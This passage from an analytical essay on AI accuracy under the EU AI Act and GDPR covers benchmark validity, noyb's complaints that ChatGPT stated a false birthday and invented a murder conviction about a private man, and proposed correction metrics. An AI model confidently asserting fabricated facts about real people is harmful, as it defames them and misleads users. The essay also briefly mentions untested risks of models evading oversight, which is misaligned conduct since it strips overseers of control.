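A model's score may also not predict how well it performs in a particular use, since film reviews in a contrast set have little in common with payslips. Tamponi and colleagues say that which changes matter depends on the use, the data and the type of model. Resistance to attacks is crucial for a self-driving car, for example, but perhaps irrelevant to an epidemiologist who forecasts the spread of a virus. For a benefits office, the important changes probably include bad scans, foreign-language documents and new payslip layouts, and COMPL-AI's robustness tests don't appear to cover any of them.

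To check whether the suite is useful for its purpose, the software company could test ten candidate models on its own reworded questions and on COMPL-AI's robustness tests, then compare the two rankings. If the rankings largely agreed, COMPL-AI would be a quick way to narrow down the candidates, although ten models would give only a rough estimate of the correlation. The company would still have to use its own questions to measure the accuracy it declares.

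Benchmarks can also omit risks that the law covers. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used an AI model to compare 194,955 benchmark questions with the risks covered by the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) reports that none of the questions tested a model's ability to evade human oversight, replicate itself or develop AI autonomously. Those risks fall under Article 55 rather than Article 15, but a provider of a high-risk system faces the same problem on a smaller scale if no public test resembles its use. *Measurement Without Validity*, which is about evaluations of AI agents, also argues that a benchmark result is incomplete without evidence that graders agree and a justification of the metric. COMPL-AI explains its choice of benchmarks at length but offers no evidence that its scores predict errors in real use.

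Guldimann and colleagues state that COMPL-AI is not official auditing software and that nobody should treat its results as legally binding. They chose only a few benchmarks per requirement, preferring breadth to depth, and the suite inherits the weaknesses of those benchmarks. They also write that they can't translate the scores into conclusions about compliance until concrete standards exist. The standard on robustness is still unfinished in December 2026, so this caveat still applies.

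### The Commission's work on benchmarks

When the Commission encourages benchmarks under Article 15(2), it should also collaborate internationally, according to Recital 74 of the AI Act. As of December 2026, it does not seem to have announced a programme specifically for this duty, but it has done related work, much of it through its Joint Research Centre (JRC):

- Researchers at the JRC reviewed the problems with benchmarks, as Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, describe. The Joint Research Centre's *AI benchmarking* (2025) lists nine challenges and mentions policy approaches that could reduce them.
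- In October 2025 the Joint Research Centre (2025) released six external studies on general-purpose models. One of them, by Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, deals with safety benchmarks.
- In February 2026 the Commission's AI Office and the JRC published an article on how much risk testing is enough, according to the Joint Research Centre's *New paper in Science* (2026).
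- The AI Office held a workshop on the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators, and reported on it in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

Most of this work concerns general-purpose models, especially those with systemic risk, whose developers already have legal duties. It gives the provider of a benefits tool little help with misspelt names. The Commission could reasonably reply that Article 15(2) requires it only to "encourage" benchmarks "as appropriate", and that a critical review of existing ones is a sensible start. The Article's wording is so weak that a breach by the Commission would be hard to show.

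Guidelines from the European Commission may offer more practical help. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover only whether a system is high-risk, but they announce further guidelines on complying with the requirements. For Article 15, Nolte and colleagues want the Commission to explain what counts as consistent performance and how to choose an accuracy metric, especially when providers also use that metric to measure robustness.

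Tamponi and colleagues propose a more specific form of encouragement, in which general standards would define shared principles, standards for each domain would identify its risks, and a regularly updated repository would collect tests and benchmarks, including new ones from providers. For benefits offices, the repository could contain invented claim files with known answers, bad scans of the same documents, and several wordings of each question. Its operator would have to keep some files secret and replace them regularly, because developers could otherwise train their models on them.

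## False statements about a person under data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also contains an accuracy duty, which applies to individual facts rather than averages. If the benefits tool gives the wrong end date for a claimant's job, she can demand a correction even if the tool is right about everyone else. Unlike Article 15 of the AI Act, this duty already applies, and it covers ordinary chatbots as well as high-risk systems.

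### One fact about one person

Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR requires personal data, which is information about an identifiable person, to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. The duty falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. For the benefits tool, that is normally the authority. The controller must take "every reasonable step" to erase or rectify inaccurate data without delay, "having regard to the purposes" of the processing (quoted by the law firm Bird & Bird). Article 16 gives each person a right to have inaccurate data about them rectified, even if the controller's data about everyone else is accurate.

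The UK kept these rules after leaving the EU. *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (2023), from the UK's data protection authority, the ICO, uses "accuracy" for the legal principle and "statistical accuracy" for the usual AI measure, the proportion of answers a system gets right. A system doesn't have to be 100% statistically accurate to comply with the legal principle, because many outputs are only informed guesses about a person. The organisation should record them as guesses, and a person affected by a wrong guess can ask the organisation to add information to counter it. The ICO links statistical accuracy mainly to the separate principle of fairness. The guidance has been under review since June 2025.

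Labelling works well for a prediction such as "likely to find work within six months", but it does little for a factual claim such as "Her job ended on 31 May", which a payslip can prove false.

If a chatbot makes a million statements about people and 99.9% of them are right, which would be exceptionally accurate for free text, 1,000 are still false, and each may give someone a claim to rectification. At 99.99%, 100 would be false, and any resulting claims would be just as strong. Compensation is harder to get because it also requires damage, and an error such as a wrong birthday seldom causes any.

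The average doesn't show how the errors are distributed among people either. Suppose the million statements concern 100,000 people, with ten statements about each, and the chatbot is 99.9% accurate. If the errors are independent, about 996 people have at least one false statement made about them. If the same 1,000 errors all fall on people who share a name with someone notorious, 100 people could have all ten of their statements wrong.

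### A wrong birthday and an invented murder

Two complaints by noyb, a privacy campaign group in Vienna, test how the principle applies to ChatGPT. The April 2024 complaint is about a date of birth. noyb described the complainant only as a public figure, but its founder, Max Schrems, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the complainant.

ChatGPT repeatedly gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure instead of answering that it didn't know, according to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (2024). He asked OpenAI to rectify or erase the date, but it refused, saying that correction was impossible. OpenAI said it could block certain prompts, such as those containing his name, but only by blocking all other information about him too. noyb also complained that OpenAI had not disclosed what data it held on him or where the data came from,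 as Article 15 of the GDPR requires (this is unrelated to Article 15 of the AI Act). noyb asked the Austrian data protection authority to investigate, order compliance and impose a fine.

Since then, there has been little beyond procedural steps. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* records that the Austrian authority attempted conciliation in May 2024. OpenAI answered the request for access a month later, though noyb considers the answer incomplete. In January 2025, Ireland's Data Protection Commission passed the complaint to a complaint-handling unit. noyb's list of its cases, *Artificial Intelligence*, still showed the complaint as pending in late October 2026.

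The other complaint concerns a Norwegian man with no public profile who asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that a court had convicted him of murdering two of his sons and attempting to murder the third, and had sentenced him to 21 years in prison. In its complaint to the Norwegian authority, noyb (2025) states that nobody has ever accused him of a crime. But the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children, which made the false claims easier to believe. When he complained to OpenAI, he received a template reply.

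By the time noyb filed the complaint in March 2025, ChatGPT had begun searching the web when users asked about people and had stopped telling the story, according to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025). noyb still asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the output and fine-tune its model to produce accurate results about the man. It also asked for a temporary restriction on processing his data and suggested a fine. noyb argued that OpenAI's Irish office was too insignificant for Ireland to lead the case, but the Irish authority became the lead authority in June 2025. noyb listed this case as pending in late November 2026. As of December 2026, neither complaint appears to have led to a decision.

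noyb's argument that the false story may remain inside the model is its least certain point. It has some support from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities. In an opinion on AI models, the EDPB (2024) found that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous, partly because someone may be able to extract the data. But the opinion is about data that went into the training. Probably nobody had ever written that this man killed his sons, so there may be no stored statement to delete, only some probability that the model will make up the same story again.

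### Whether probability is an excuse

OpenAI warns users that ChatGPT can make mistakes, and in its terms it attributes inaccurate output to the "probabilistic nature" of machine learning. In May 2024, a European Data Protection Board (EDPB) taskforce concluded that such transparency helps users avoid misinterpreting the output but is "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024). The taskforce still said that developers must tell users explicitly that generated text may be biased or made up, according to GRIP's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges*. It also noted that OpenAI steers people towards erasure when rectification isn't technically feasible.

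So the taskforce did not accept probability as an excuse, though it called its views preliminary. The ICO's *Accuracy of training data and model outputs* reports a practical reason for this position, which came from a law firm responding to the ICO's consultation on generative AI. The firm warned that developers may invest less in accuracy if disclaimers are enough for compliance. The ICO says the statistical accuracy required depends on a model's purpose, so a model that people use for inspiration can be less accurate than one they consult for facts. Developers replied that deployers and users choose the purpose and are therefore chiefly responsible. This argument is weak when a chatbot answers "Who is this person?" in the tone of an encyclopedia.

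Barczentewicz, in *AI hallucinations, EU GDPR, and the importance of cautious optimism*, argues that a false output is not automatically a breach, because treating it as one would make accuracy an absolute requirement. The words "every reasonable step" support this reading. Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, argues that whether a made-up statement is personal data at all depends on whether it appears fictional or factual. A murder in a short story that a user requested would probably fall outside the accuracy principle. The Norwegian, however, asked for facts, and the answer read like a news report.

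The dispute is therefore mostly about which steps are reasonable. Declining to give a private person's birthday takes a developer very little effort. Checking every accusation of a serious crime against a source before showing it takes more, but seems proportionate to the harm.

No authority has settled how data protection law applies to false statements that chatbots make about people. Italy fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, and a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the Italian decision was the only final GDPR decision in Europe about ChatGPT's launch period. The findings the article lists concern the legal basis for training, transparency, a data breach and age checks, not accuracy.

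### Figures that an authority could check

An order to "eliminate inaccurate results" about someone is hard to enforce without a way to measure compliance. An overall accuracy rate can help show whether a company took reasonable steps, but other figures are better suited to an individual right.

One measure is the error rate per named person, the share of people about whom a chatbot makes at least one false statement when asked a fixed set of questions. Volunteers could supply the true answers about themselves. If a chatbot makes false statements about 10 of 1,000 volunteers, the rate is 1%, with a 95% interval from 0.5% to 1.8%. The sample should include many people who rarely appear online, because a chatbot's training data contains less about them. The evaluator should also report the number of questions, since more questions give the chatbot more chances to err. Invented crimes should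 be counted separately from wrong birthdays. A chatbot can lower its error rate by declining to answer questions about private people, which is mostly desirable in this context.

Time to correction runs from a person's request until the system stops making the false statement. The GDPR gives controllers one month to report what they have done about a request, or three in complicated cases, and these deadlines are a natural benchmark. The average time for completed corrections can mislead because it omits errors that are never corrected. If a company corrects 80 of 100 errors in five days each and never corrects the other 20, its average is five days. The share still uncorrected after a month, 20%, is more informative.

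Recurrence after correction is the share of later answers that repeat the error. If none of 300 answers repeats it, the rule of three supports a rate below 1%. The evaluator also has to know how often the error occurred before the correction. If ChatGPT had told the murder story in only 1 of 500 answers and OpenAI had changed nothing, the chance of 300 answers without it would still be 0.998³⁰⁰, or 55%. The test should use several wordings and be repeated after each model update. It should also be run without web search where users can switch it off, because search may only hide the problem. Such testing is practical, since OpenAI already checks whether new models repeat errors that users reported.

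A filter that blocks a person's name would reduce recurrence of the false statement to zero, but it would also block every true statement about them. The evaluator should therefore also measure how many correct answers about the person remain. For a public figure like Schrems, losing those answers could matter more to the public than a wrong birthday.

Errors are easier to correct in the benefits tool because it answers from a file. If the employer's letter contains the wrong date, the authority can correct the record. But if the letter is right and the tool misreads the scan, the file has no error to correct. The software company would have to let caseworkers enter a verified date that overrides the tool's reading, then check that the tool uses it.

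### Can more accuracy do more harm?

Li, Yi and Chen (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, object to making accuracy the main remedy for hallucination. Their "accuracy paradox" is that users trust a more accurate model's answers more and check them less, so the remaining errors do more damage. They add that an answer can mislead without containing a false statement, for instance by flattering the user or presenting a disputed view as a consensus. They consider the GDPR's accuracy principle poorly suited to such cases because it presupposes an error that someone can locate and correct.

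The argument about trust can hold if people check a more accurate tool so much less that more errors get through. Suppose a tool makes 100 errors in 1,000 answers, and caseworkers check 95% of the answers and catch every error in those they check. They miss about 5 errors. An improved version makes 10 errors in 1,000 answers, but caseworkers check only 40% of the answers, so they miss about 6 errors, one more than before.

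But this requires users who checked nearly everything before. If the caseworkers had checked only half of the first version's answers, they would have missed 50 errors. With the improved version, they could miss at most 10, even if they stopped checking altogether. Most chatbot users probably check far less than 95% of answers, so higher accuracy should usually help them. Li and colleagues cite research showing that people think less critically when they have more confidence in AI, but this doesn't establish that the total harm rises. They also sometimes treat accuracy as if it were fluency, but a fluent falsehood lowers accuracy when a grader compares it with the facts.

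Li and colleagues want developers to keep improving accuracy, but they also want models to express uncertainty and abstain when appropriate. This is sensible and largely compatible with measuring calibration. An authority could also measure the supposed paradox directly by planting known errors in a tool's answers and counting how many of them caseworkers catch.

Li and colleagues write that Article 15 of the AI Act applies only to systems listed in Annex III, but it also covers high-risk products under Annex I, such as the melanoma detector. They also give evaluating CVs as an example of a "legally unclassified" task. However, Annex III lists recruitment systems that filter applications and evaluate candidates, and they name employment as an Annex III domain in the same paragraph. The accuracy duty will therefore normally apply to a language model that ranks CVs. Their broader point still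 holds for other uses, such as a tool that summarises contracts for a law firm, which would usually fall outside both annexes.

### A duty to tell the truth

In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) warn about "careless speech", their term for plausible, confident output that contains factual errors, misleading references or biased information. Each instance may be minor, but they expect the accumulated effect to damage science, education and shared knowledge in democracies. They find only limited, sector-specific truth duties in EU law and propose a general duty for providers to align their language models with truth through open, democratic processes.

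Such a duty would fill a gap, since the GDPR protects only identifiable people. If a chatbot invents a historical event or misstates the dose of a medicine, there may be nobody who can complain under the GDPR.

One objection to an accuracy duty is that someone would have to decide what is true. Li and colleagues warn that truth is often contested in politics, history and ethics, and that developers under legal pressure may reproduce the dominant view. Democratic processes might reduce this risk, but a majority can be wrong too. A narrower duty, limited to statements that someone can check against a reliable record, would avoid most of the problem. It would cover birthdays, convictions and doses, but miss much of the subtle bias that worries Wachter and colleagues.

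Even a narrow duty could not forbid all errors, because no current model could comply. Legislators would instead have to require reasonable precautions or set a maximum error rate, and then choose a metric and a threshold, as under Article 15. They would also have to decide how to treat refusals to answer.
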